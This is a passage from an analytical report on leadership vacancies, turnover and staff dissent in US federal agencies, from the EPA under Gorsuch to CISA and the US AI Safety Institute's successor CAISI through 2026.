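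It is harder to say whether staff objected mainly to Gorsuch's policies or to her management. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a mathematical model in which civil servants who care about policy lose motivation when a president imposes policies they dislike, and some quit to avoid being implicated. Moderates are the most likely to leave, while some with more extreme views may stay and wait. Kaufman and Sanjour did stay, but Golden found little sign that disagreement over policy drove departures from the EPA under Gorsuch. Her interviewees mostly attributed them to transfers, reorganisations and conflicts with individual appointees, so the model fits the EPA less well than it fits the civil rights lawyers.

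Ruckelshaus's record also suggests that management mattered a lot. He was fairly conservative on environmental questions and introduced a method of weighing health risks against costs that departed from earlier practice, yet none of Golden's interviewees complained about it. The White House continued to block new rules, and he lost a fight with its budget director over acid rain, but staff accepted these defeats from a leader who had listened to them.

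But Ruckelshaus restored enforcement at the same time, so the lawyers also had policy reasons to be happier. Their own explanations leave the cause unclear. One supervisor said that people had left under Gorsuch largely out of frustration that they "couldn't do good work", which could refer to the constant reorganisations or to an administration that did not want the work done.

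## Vacant and acting leadership in US federal agencies since 2017

Anne Gorsuch ran the EPA for almost two years, so its staff knew who was in charge, but since 2017 many US federal agencies have gone months or years without a permanent head. Researchers can measure these vacancies unusually well because more than 1,300 federal posts require a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, and public records show who held each post and when.

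When one of these posts falls vacant, the top deputy usually becomes acting head, but the president can pick certain other officials instead. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 generally limits acting service to 210 days, plus another 90 at the start of a new presidency. Acting officials can stay longer while the Senate considers a nominee, and if the nomination fails, a new 210-day period begins. After that, the agency can often delegate the same duties to the same person without the acting title. Staff may therefore work for years under someone the president could replace at short notice.

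Vacant leadership posts were a problem before Donald Trump's presidency. Piper and Lewis note in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2022) that, on average, a quarter of key Senate-confirmed posts were vacant between 1977 and 2005.

### Departures since January 2025

By mid-July 2026, 18 months into Trump's second term, 27 Senate-confirmed officials had left the Cabinet departments, according to *Quiet Chaos*, an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the federal government. They included three Cabinet secretaries and the heads of the Food and Drug Administration and the Internal Revenue Service, but also general counsels and other officials who did not run an agency.

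The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* covers political appointees who do not need Senate confirmation, from senior managers to junior assistants. The table compares both groups at the same point in four presidential terms.

| Term | Senate-confirmed officials who left | Other appointees who left | Share of other appointees who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, first | 1 to 7 | 426 | 20.4% |
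| Trump, first | 11 | 592 | 28.3% |
| Biden | 1 to 7 | 432 | 18.4% |
| Trump, second | 27 | 934 | 24.6% |

The 934 departures are a record partly because Trump appointed so many people. A larger share of his appointees had left by the same point in his first term. The number of appointees is a less convincing explanation for the Senate-confirmed departures, which were more than six times the average under George W. Bush, Obama and Biden.

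The 27 officials waited almost five months for confirmation and then served for eight months on average. This average was bound to be low because it covers only officials who left within the first 18 months, and one who waited five months could have served for only about 13. It is therefore a poor guide to how long a typical appointee will stay.

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had the highest departure rate of any Cabinet department among the other appointees, at 32.4%. These figures leave out people who moved to another job within the administration, so the figures probably undercount how often staff got a new boss.

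Replacements have also been slow. Trump had made 578 nominations to Senate-confirmed posts by July 2026, 14% fewer than the average for presidents from Reagan to Biden. The White House had only nine staff with "personnel" in their job titles, compared with 13 to 17 at the same point in the three previous administrations. Trump may also want fewer confirmed officials. In his first term he said he liked acting officials because they gave him "more flexibility".

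If a president leaves a post vacant on purpose, his plans for the agency may cause both the vacancy and the staff discontent. The gypsum plant and FBI cases present the same difficulty, because in each the new leader arrived with new orders.

### CISA without a confirmed director

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian government networks and helps companies defend critical infrastructure. It had no Senate-confirmed director for nearly 22 months after Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala, who joined as deputy director that May, served as acting director until the Department of Homeland Security moved him to another job in February 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. Nick Andersen then took over as acting director.

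Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited more than a year for a Senate vote on his nomination to lead CISA. Senator Rick Scott of Florida reportedly blocked him because the Department of Homeland Security had cancelled a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard, and the White House withdrew the nomination on 27 April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*.

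On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* reports that Andersen was running out of days as acting director and that a nomination could pause the time limit. If a new 210-day period began when Plankey's nomination ended, it would have run out on 23 November, two weeks after Trump named LoSapio. The timing may have had more to do with keeping Andersen in place than with finding a permanent director.

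CISA has lost staff as well as its director. Its workforce has shrunk by about a third since Trump returned to office, according to a Reuters report relayed by Enikos.gr's *Ο Μάικλ ΛοΣάπιο αναλαμβάνει τη διεύθυνση της CISA εν μέσω αυξανόμενων κυβερνοαπειλών*. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* reports that the administration has proposed eliminating about 867 more positions. At his Senate hearing on 19 November, LoSapio would not commit to asking for more money or staff, saying he first had to assess the agency's needs.

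Many companies that used to work with CISA no longer trust it for guidance or help, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*. The article lists layoffs, programme freezes and political attacks among the agency's troubles, any of which could have damaged that trust even without a leadership vacancy. It also reports that Andersen, the acting director, has earned respect from both parties, so an acting leader can evidently win politicians' confidence even while the agency is losing companies' trust.

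### Long vacancies and agency performance

The effects of the vacancy and the cuts are impossible to separate by looking at one agency. Piper and Lewis compared 77 agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation, counting the months each went without a confirmed head between Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and 22 June 2020. The average was 17 months of a possible 42.

They then asked federal executives, both political appointees and senior career officials, to rate from 1 to 5 how well their own agency carried out its mission. Of 16,232 people, 1,485 (9.1%) completed the survey. The average agency rating was 3.92, with a standard deviation (how widely the ratings varied between agencies) of 0.49.

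Longer vacancies went with lower ratings. In the simplest version of the analysis, the difference is

*change in rating* = −*b* × *months vacant*

where *b* was between 0.006 and 0.011, depending on which other features of the agency Piper and Lewis took into account. For an agency with no confirmed head for the whole 42 months, the predicted rating was lower by between 42 × 0.006 ≈ 0.25 and 42 × 0.011 ≈ 0.46. They summarise this as about one standard deviation after three to four years of vacancy, which matches the higher estimate. The lower estimate is about half a standard deviation, and it could plausibly have arisen by chance.

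Piper and Lewis also separated vacancy from turnover, which earlier research had often confused. During Trump's first term, the Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, counting acting ones, but its top post was vacant for only about four months. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had a single leader, but its top post was vacant for the whole term because the Senate never confirmed the nominee. After accounting for the length of vacancies, Piper and Lewis found no clear relationship between the number of leadership changes and performance.

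#### Why vacancies might do harm

Acting heads have little reason to start work they will not be there to finish. Those in the study served for 10 to 11 months on average, about half as long as confirmed heads, and the most common stay was about three months. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, a 2025 follow-up by Richardson, Piper and Lewis, illustrates this with the government's personnel office. The office has a long-standing backlog of retirement claims because employees process them by hand in a disused limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Replacing the system would take years and the help of hundreds of other agencies. Kathleen McGettigan, a career official who was acting director for the first half of 2021, could not have seen such a project through.

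Career staff may likewise put little effort into an acting head's plans if the next head is likely to drop them, and they know an acting head cannot reward or punish them for long. They may also take a long vacancy as a sign that the president and Congress do not value their work. Congress and others outside the agency may withhold money and cooperation until a permanent head arrives.

Piper and Lewis tested these explanations with other questions from the same survey, which used scales from 0 to 4.

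| What executives rated | Estimated change for every 12 months vacant |
|---|---|
| Agency invests now for future success | −0.11 |
| Satisfaction with the agency | −0.12 |
| Agency has a sense of urgency | No clear change |
| Political appointees' effort to give the agency what it needs | −0.20 |
| Congressional committees' effort | −0.11 |
| White House's effort | No clear change |

Support of political appointees dropped the most. Satisfaction is the closest of these measures to trust, but an executive can be dissatisfied with a slow, underfunded agency and still expect it to treat people fairly. The survey results do not show whether anyone leaked or complained.

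Executives may not judge their own agencies honestly. Piper and Lewis argue that this would hide some of the harm vacancies cause, since people who run an agency during a vacancy have more reason to flatter it. Struggling agencies may also have more trouble finding leaders, so poor performance could lead to vacancies. Piper and Lewis found no clear sign that agencies with less skilled workforces under Obama had longer vacancies under Trump, but a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that possibility.

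### Ratings from other agencies

The follow-up study used outsiders' ratings instead of self-assessments. In the same 2020 survey, executives named the three agencies they worked with most and rated those three and two others. Richardson and colleagues used 4,555 of these ratings to estimate the performance of 142 agencies.

Some raters give almost everything a 4, while others rarely go above 3. Because most executives rated several agencies, the researchers could estimate how each person used the scale and correct for it. They also gave more weight to people who worked closely with the agency they were rating. The resulting scores run from −1.96 to 1.41, with a standard deviation of 0.78.

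Scores were 0.14 to 0.17 lower for each year a post was vacant. If the post was vacant from the inauguration to the survey, the score was about 0.50 lower, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. The first study found a similar pattern, but the respondents in this one had less reason to flatter the agency.

The outside ratings also showed that the harm slows down. The equation for all the agencies, with rounded coefficients, is

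*change in score* = −0.029*m* + 0.0004*m*²

where *m* is the number of months vacant. The score falls by about 0.29 in the first year, a further 0.18 in the second and only 0.06 in the third. Staff and outside partners may stop waiting for a permanent head and start treating the acting one as such. If so, the first year of a vacancy would be the most damaging, and an acting head who expected to stay might take on bigger problems.

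Partisanship could have distorted the ratings, since Democrats and Republicans may judge the same agency's work differently. On the original scale of 1 to 5, Democrats rated agencies 0.12 lower than independents did, and Republicans rated them 0.17 higher. But the two parties mostly agreed on which agencies did well, and when Richardson and colleagues removed the agencies on which the parties clearly disagreed, the link between vacancies and low scores became slightly stronger. The EPA scored −1.43, near the bottom, with no clear difference between the parties. Repeated policy reversals may have left both sides dissatisfied.

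Among agencies with equally long vacancies, those that had more leaders scored higher, by about 0.1 for each additional leader. This does not fit the view that turnover itself is harmful, but replacing leaders is unlikely to be what improves an agency. Presidents and senators probably put more effort into finding successors for agencies they care about, and those agencies also get more support in other ways. No post in the study had more than four leaders in three and a half years, so the result is weak evidence about agencies that change heads every few months.

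On its own, vacancy length explained only about 1% of the variation in agencies' outside scores (a correlation of −0.11). Outsiders may also mark an agency down because they know it has no permanent head. The second study measures performance better, but both studies rely on the same survey, taken during the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it adds no evidence from another period.

### Senior staff who are happier during vacancies

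Earlier data on senior career staff suggest the opposite. Rutherford and Hameduddin (2023), in *Vacancies among appointees in US federal agencies*, used several years of government staff surveys from before Trump took office to test whether vacancies in an agency's top one or two posts affected its upper-level employees. These employees tended to report higher job satisfaction when the top post was vacant, and they may also have been less likely to want to leave.

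In Grossmann's *How Bureaucrats deal with political chaos above* (2024), a podcast interview, Amanda Rutherford suggested that career staff might feel less political pressure during a vacancy and have more freedom to use their expertise. She did not conclude that vacancies were harmless, since an acting head may have less legitimacy and weaker relationships outside the agency. She also warned that people who say they intend to leave do not always leave.

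Staff can be more content while their agency performs worse. An acting director who postpones every difficult decision may be pleasant to work for. At the Office of Personnel Management, for example, a manager might enjoy six months without political interference while the backlog of retirement claims grows.

The effect also depends on whom the acting official replaces. Career officials often fill in during vacancies, and staff seem to like working for them. Units with career leaders scored 69.4 out of 100 for employee engagement, seven points more than those with Senate-confirmed leaders, according to Government Executive's *Agencies With Career Leaders Have More Satisfied Employees* (2022). NASA is an exception, since a political appointee leads it and its staff are among the most satisfied in government. At the EPA, staff celebrated when Gorsuch resigned, even though her departure left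 the agency without a permanent administrator for two months.

This does not fully resolve the conflict, because Piper and Lewis found lower satisfaction and performance in agencies with long vacancies. Perhaps staff welcome a vacancy at first but feel neglected by the third year. The difference in periods may also matter, since a vacancy before Trump was often an ordinary gap between appointees, while under him it could look like part of a campaign against the agency. Piper and Lewis also surveyed some political appointees, who have less reason to welcome a vacancy. These explanations have not been tested directly, which would require following the same staff before, during and after a vacancy.

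These results suggest that a vacant director's post at an oversight body is weak evidence of distrust among its staff. Staff who disliked the previous director or fear the next one may prefer the acting head.

### Resistance among civil servants, 2017–20

*Walking the Moral Tightrope* (2023), by Hamilton College sociologist Jaime Kucinskas and independent scholar Yvonne Zylan, draws on interviews with civil servants during Trump's first term. It examines what unhappy staff do, which satisfaction surveys do not show.

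In 2017, research teams looking for people who might resist handed out questionnaires at two protest marches in Washington, one for science and one about climate change. Of the 391 people who answered, 12 said they were federal civil servants and would give an interview, but only seven gave one. The researchers found their other interviewees mainly through professional contacts and introductions from people they had already interviewed.

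The researchers spoke to 77 people. Of these, 66 worked for the government as career staff or contractors, and the other 11 had left after serving in earlier periods of conflict, including at the EPA under Gorsuch. The study draws on 127 interviews, according to Hamilton College, because the researchers spoke to many people more than once. They interviewed about 40 people in 2017, more than 60 in 2018, and a smaller group in 2019–20, when the pandemic cut the interviews short. Many of the interviewees came from the EPA, the State Department and the health department, where political conflict was greatest.

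Conditions in these places were often bad. Interviewees said appointees distrusted them, shut them out of decisions and threatened people who asked questions. They also described disorder at the top. One project manager did not know whether to support their own project in public because a member of the Trump family liked it and an appointee did not. If instability drove staff to act outside official channels, these people should have been among those who did so.

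Few of them did much. The forms of resistance that Kucinskas described to Grossmann were mostly mild:

- Some staff avoided the words "climate change" and called the same work something else, though others said they adjusted their language for every new administration.
- Some complained to colleagues in private, with little effect.
- Some kept records of conduct they thought was wrong.
- A few worked slowly on purpose, but most rejected this because it went against their idea of public service.
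- About five people openly opposed their appointees.

One of the five, a lawyer, told an appointee that what they wanted was illegal, and refused to sign a document after someone had changed it to mean the opposite. Another kept doing his job as before while he had no appointee above him, although he thought the administration would have wanted something else. Even the boldest resistance in these cases stayed inside the agency, and the people who resisted most openly also helped the appointees with many of their other plans.

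Kucinskas said that such people acted when they felt safe and thought they could achieve something. A more senior Republican appointee protected the lawyer, while the other employee worked during a leadership vacancy. When a new appointee arrived above him, he and some of his colleagues began to comply. The vacancy had let staff continue their work without needing to go to the press, but the departure of a protective superior could silence someone who had been willing to object internally.

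Some leaks occurred, but interviewees thought appointees were behind some of them, judging by who had been in the meetings. Appointees also used the word "leak" loosely and sometimes accused staff of leaking information that campaign groups had found on government websites. One civil servant defended an internal warning by saying, "If I wanted to leak something, I just leak it." Reports of a leaking bureaucracy may therefore exaggerate how much career staff leaked.

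Opponents of Trump were heavily overrepresented in the sample, since everyone described their politics as centrist or Democratic and some had attended protests. This makes the finding that resistance was scarce more convincing. But like Golden's earlier interviews, the study is better evidence about ordinary staff than about the few who acted in secret, who had good reason to avoid being interviewed. Of the 12 civil servants at the marches who agreed to an interview, five never gave one.

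The study also cannot isolate the effect of turnover, because hostile appointees, infighting and incompetence often occurred in the same offices, and Kucinskas found that interviewees experienced them together. It has no comparison group of equally unstable agencies with friendly appointees. It is still evidence against the simple claim that instability usually drives staff outside official channels, because these staff faced both instability and strong political disagreement and still took little public action. Asked about the finding, Rutherford pointed out that federal staff are used to changes at the top every few years and often expect to outlast a policy they dislike.

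### Complaint bodies without leaders

Turnover can also affect the official channels. An insider may trust the complaints procedure more than they trust the director, but in the federal government the president appoints many of the people who run such procedures.

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees against dismissal and other punishments, including retaliation for whistleblowing. It needs at least two of its three members to issue final decisions, and it had fewer than two from January 2017 to March 2022, according to a Partnership for Public Service study of trust among federal employees. Administrative judges kept hearing cases, but if either side asked the board to review a ruling, the case had to wait. By March 2022, more than 3,500 cases were waiting. A whistleblower who had won before a judge could wait years for a final decision if the agency asked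 for a review.

The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers and can take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. A judge reinstated him, but an appeals court allowed the dismissal to take effect in March, and he dropped his case. Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. In September, a federal judge found that those dismissals broke the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general.

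These dismissals differ from the board's loss of its quorum because an inspector general's office can still receive complaints under an acting head. But employees may hesitate to use the office after seeing the president remove the person in charge. A complaint about a political appointee also puts an acting head who hopes for the permanent job in an awkward position.

The invented figures from the earlier worked example can show how losing a working appeals board might push people towards leaks. With a trusted director in post, reporting inside was worth 40 and going outside 25. Suppose that losing the board makes retaliation harder to reverse and raises the expected harm of an internal report from 10 to 30. Reporting inside is then worth only 20, so the employee goes outside, although the director is the same and just as likely to act. The expected harm of leaking changes less, because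 an anonymous leaker relies more on secrecy than on the board.

Employees may not reason this way. In late 2021, almost five years into the board's period without a quorum, the Partnership for Public Service surveyed 475 federal employees. In the survey, 62% said they knew how to report a violation of civil service rules, and 90% of that group said they would do so. About 56% of respondents therefore knew how to report and were willing to (0.62 × 0.90). Far more respondents did not know how to report (38%) than knew but would not (6%). Many in the latter group said they lacked protection from retaliation.

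Respondents who were familiar with the board and the other enforcement bodies still trusted them to a little more than a "moderate extent" on average. Perhaps they did not know the board had stopped issuing final decisions, or assumed they would never need it. The survey went to graduates of the organisation's own training programmes, and only 10% replied, so it can't represent the whole workforce. It also recorded intentions to report rather than actual reporting.

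The survey did not ask where people took complaints when an official body could not act. To show that complaints had moved elsewhere, researchers would need yearly counts for each route from before and after January 2017, including appeals to the board, disclosures to the Special Counsel and inspectors general, and approaches to Congress and the press. A fall in official complaints alone would not be enough, because it could also mean that employees gave up and said nothing.

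## The US AI Safety Institute and its successor, 2023–26

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, led it for a year. In 2026 its successor, CAISI, had three heads within about three months. The government also changed the body's mission, its name and the officials above it, so any discontent among staff could have several causes. Evidence about what staff thought or did is thin and comes mostly from anonymous sources.

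### Heads of the institute since 2024

| Period | Head | Days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 – 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | 364 | Permanent |
| 5 February 2025 – 20 April 2026 | Unclear | 439 | Unclear |
| 20–23 April 2026 | Collin Burns | 4 | Chosen as director, but accounts differ on whether he had fully taken up the post |
| Late April – 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall | About 87 | Director, though an official later called the appointment temporary |
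| From 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman | 127 by 24 November | Acting, while also director of NIST |

Kelly's dates come from Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Fall's start date is less certain. Commerce announced his appointment on 23 April, but according to MeriTalk, he joined a week after the Washington Post reported Burns's removal, which would shorten his tenure to about 80 days.

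Press accounts of the 2026 changes do not name anyone who led the body in the 14 months between Kelly and Burns. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third head of AI testing the Trump administration lost in about a year, but names only Fall and Burns. The unnamed head may be Kelly, though she left 17 months before Fall, or someone who ran the institute after her.

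The vacant share of the 657 days between Kelly's departure and 24 November 2026 therefore depends on what one assumes:

- If a permanent director served throughout the unclear period, the only vacancy is Raman's time as acting head, and the share is 127/657 ≈ 19%.
- If nobody held the post permanently in that period, it is (439 + 127)/657 ≈ 86%.
- If Fall was also a caretaker, it is (439 + 87 + 127)/657 ≈ 99%.

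The only permanent director after Kelly was Burns, who was in the post for four days. Commerce maintains that he was still in onboarding when it chose someone else. If so, the centre had no established permanent director for the entire 657 days.

The CAISI post does not appear to need a Senate vote, since Commerce replaced Burns with Fall within days. Senate delays, which helped leave CISA without a confirmed director, therefore do not explain these gaps. In July 2026 the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Four months later, the centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed no director.

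### Objections to Paul Christiano in 2024

The first reported conflict over the institute's leadership came a month after Kelly took up her post. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior post at the institute. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit.

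NIST employees reportedly objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways of helping others, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's distant future. They feared that his views would compromise the institute's objectivity, according to the reports. Critics of effective altruism say it diverts attention from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, to hypothetical catastrophes. One source also alleged that the agency had rushed Christiano through hiring and that nobody had known about it until that day. The appointment reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

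VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", both anonymous, and did not say how many people had threatened to leave. Readers soon questioned whether the sources worked at NIST, since the article did not describe them as employees. Others replied that a reporter might leave out the employer to protect a source. Even if both sources worked there, the story could reflect the views of only two unhappy employees.

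The only person quoted by name, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, did not confirm the threats. He considered Christiano extremely qualified for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. He said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made top scientists quit.

Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models. VentureBeat had reported threats to resign, but no resignations.

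If NIST employees did speak to VentureBeat, they went outside official channels, but turnover could not have been the cause, because the institute was four months old and still had its first director. The leak also came before the appointment and was presumably meant to stop it. At most, the episode suggests that staff may go to the press over a single appointment when they reject the principles they associate with the newcomer. This fits the model of trust described earlier, in which a leader's integrity depends on whether others find the leader's principles acceptable.

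### Kelly's departure and the change of mission

Kelly left 16 days after Donald Trump returned to office. Trump had already revoked the Biden order on AI under which the institute worked. People familiar with the matter had told reporters anonymously that she would leave by the end of the week, according to South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course*. Kelly made no complaint in her public LinkedIn post, where she wrote that she was confident the institute's future was "bright" and its mission "vital".

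A plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST followed almost at once, according to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025). Axios reported that the plan could "gut" the institute. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so the plan threatened the 15-month-old institute more than older parts of the agency. Frazier wrote before the planned dismissals took place and gave no figure for the institute.

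By June 2025 NIST also had gaps in management outside the institute. Alongside the renaming of the institute, NIST (2025) announced changes including an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and an acting director of the office that coordinates standards. NIST itself later had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, whom it quoted on a new agreement with the research organisation MITRE. An employee who distrusted the institute's leadership would have found that many managers above and around the institute were in temporary posts.

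Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the new name in late May 2025, before any official announcement, citing two sources. One had seen a draft press release that left most of the institute's responsibilities unchanged. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security.

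The change affected some jobs more than others. Christiano's original task had been to test models for capabilities that could threaten national security, and CAISI still had to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks. A specialist in biological risks might have noticed little difference in the work. CAISI also kept making voluntary agreements with developers. But the 2024 leadership team had included a senior adviser for relations with civil society and a head of international engagement who worked on common approaches to testing. The 2025 mission did not mention civil society, and its international task was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so someone hired to build an international safety network had good reason to object.

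Even CAISI's role in evaluations was somewhat uncertain. The mission Lutnick announced in June 2025 included leading evaluations of its own. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described its main task as producing standards, after which, he said, industry could "do all the evals that they ever imagined", FedScoop reported.

### Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. The accounts of how Burns lost the job differ. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's account, and *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic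 Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's.

| Point | Washington Post's anonymous sources | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Had he started? | Yes, on Monday | He was in onboarding |
| Who ended the appointment? | The White House, on Thursday | The department |
| Why? | Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic | It had decided "to move in a different direction" |

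The disagreement over whether Burns had started may be mostly about wording, because people often spend their first week in a new job on onboarding. According to a note on Mitchell's article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI, which is consistent with his having started. The Associated Press later described him as "hired and then fired within days".

According to MeriTalk, the Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind, so its statement does not contradict this explanation. Commerce presumably knew about Burns's previous job when it chose him, so the White House may have vetoed an appointment that Commerce had already made. This is the more convincing account, although it relies on people who described private conversations and may have wanted to embarrass one side.

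The removal could have damaged trust even among staff who had never met Burns. Many people with experience testing advanced models gained it at the companies that build them. If the White House removed Burns for having worked at one of them, other former employees of that company might reasonably have worried about their own jobs. But no source reports how CAISI's staff reacted.

### Fall's resignation

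The Commerce spokesman who announced Fall's appointment in April called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not describe the job as temporary. A department official did so after Fall resigned. Two details lend the official's account some support. Bennet (2026) notes in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall had been a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, which made him easy to appoint at short notice. The official also said that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had become NIST director only 20 days earlier, so on this account he began looking for a new CAISI director almost as soon as he arrived.

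The administration gave no reason for the resignation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CNews' *Директор по ИИ в администрации Трампа подал в отставку, проработав три месяца* (2026) notes that the resignation came just after the Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful new model, which started an argument in Washington about restricting Chinese AI. If Raman was already looking for a successor, though, the release did not prompt the change.

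Fall may have had little authority to lose. Earlier in July, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of cybersecurity weaknesses, and had included the Commerce Department but not CAISI. Around the time of Fall's appointment, according to CNA, Lutnick had also invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI, so Fall probably shared control of it with people outside the department from the start.

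### New superiors at the White House

The centre's ties with the White House became closer after Fall left. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave coordination problems with Commerce as the reason. Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could allow political interference in the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more influence and money.

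The officials above the centre were changing too.

| Post | Changes |
|---|---|
| NIST director | Burkhardt served as acting director; Raman took office on 30 June 2026 |
| White House AI adviser | David Sacks left in March 2026; Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence, took charge of AI policy in October |
| National cyber director | Cairncross held the post in October 2026; by late November Clayton was due to run the office temporarily |

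Raman's dates come from ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). DiMolfetta reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026) that Clayton would add the cyber job to his intelligence and AI duties while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation. This change would apparently remove one of the two White House officials who had been helping to manage the centre, weeks after the plan for its staff to report to him became public.

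A tester at the centre who thought a superior had suppressed a result would have found it hard to know who could act on a complaint. The acting director also ran NIST. Kratsios and the national cyber director helped manage the centre, and Clayton coordinated AI policy on top of his other work. Any of them might have referred the complaint to another, similar to the "run-around" that angered the gypsum workers Gouldner studied.

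When the centre became CAISSI in September or early October 2026, its published duties barely changed from 2025, except that "SI", for "super intelligence", replaced "AI". According to The National (2026), NIST had already dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a partner group from the Biden years, and told it to focus on innovation and adoption. The second renaming therefore gave staff less reason to object than the first, which had changed their duties.

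A change in what the centre published may matter more to them. Before Fall resigned, CAISI had issued assessments of Chinese models, including a model that Z.ai released in mid-June. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped making such reports public. CAISI still publishes other material, and NIST has announced guidance under the CAISI name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The reports seem to have stopped at about the time Fall left, but no source explains who decided this or whether his departure was related.

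### What reached the press

Since early 2025, anonymous sources have told reporters about several changes at the centre.

| Date | What they disclosed | How reporters described them |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kelly's coming departure | People familiar with the matter |
| May 2025 | The planned renaming | Two sources familiar with the matter |
| April 2026 | The White House's removal of Burns | People describing private conversations |
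| October 2026 | The co-management and the planned move of three officials | A White House official and a senior Commerce official |
| November 2026 | The request to report informally to the White House | Two former government officials |

The plan to dismiss probationary employees also reached the press in February 2025, though Frazier does not say how Axios learned of it.

None of these descriptions identifies a source as an employee of the centre, and the clearest, from October 2026, point to officials above it. Golden's and Kucinskas's interviewees likewise suspected that political appointees did much of the leaking at their agencies. Some of the disclosures may have been authorised briefings, in which case the sources were not acting outside official channels.

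The order of events does not support a simple link between turnover and leaks either. News of Kelly's exit leaked before she left, so her absence cannot have caused that leak. The institute's future name and duties leaked almost four months later, but whoever disclosed them may have cared more about those changes than about who was in charge. The November disclosure followed several changes at once, so its cause is also unclear.

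The period from April to July 2026 comes closest to isolating the effect of turnover, because CAISI had three successive heads while its published mission stayed the same. If rapid turnover alone led staff to talk to the press, disclosures should have increased in these months. The Post did obtain an inside account of Burns's removal, but its sources could have been people at the White House or Commerce, or people close to Burns, rather than CAISI staff. The co-management arrangement also began at about this time, so its effect can't be fully separated from that of turnover.

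Other responses are harder to trace. The Associated Press reports that the centre "has experienced departures", without saying how many people left or why. Those who left may have disliked the new mission, feared for their jobs or taken better-paid work at an AI company. None of the reports on the leadership changes quotes a public complaint from Burns or Fall.

### Interpreting the lack of open dissent

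Those reports also do not mention a survey of trust among the centre's staff, a formal complaint or a named whistleblower. Staff may still have complained. Inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel normally keep a complainant's identity confidential, and an employee who complained to a manager would have no reason to tell a reporter.

The centre is also too small for a lack of named whistleblowers to mean much. Its $10 million budget could hardly pay for more than about 100 people. At the rate of open whistleblowing at the EPA under Gorsuch, 0.03% of the workforce, a body of 100 would have

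100 × 0.0003 = 0.03

open whistleblowers. Staff at the centre could therefore be as unhappy as the EPA's were, and the most likely number of public whistleblowers would still be zero.

Staff at a small body also find it harder to stay anonymous. If only five people knew about a cancelled evaluation, a leak about it would put all five under suspicion. The former officials wanted to protect current staff, which is evidence that they feared retaliation, but not that the centre had punished anyone.

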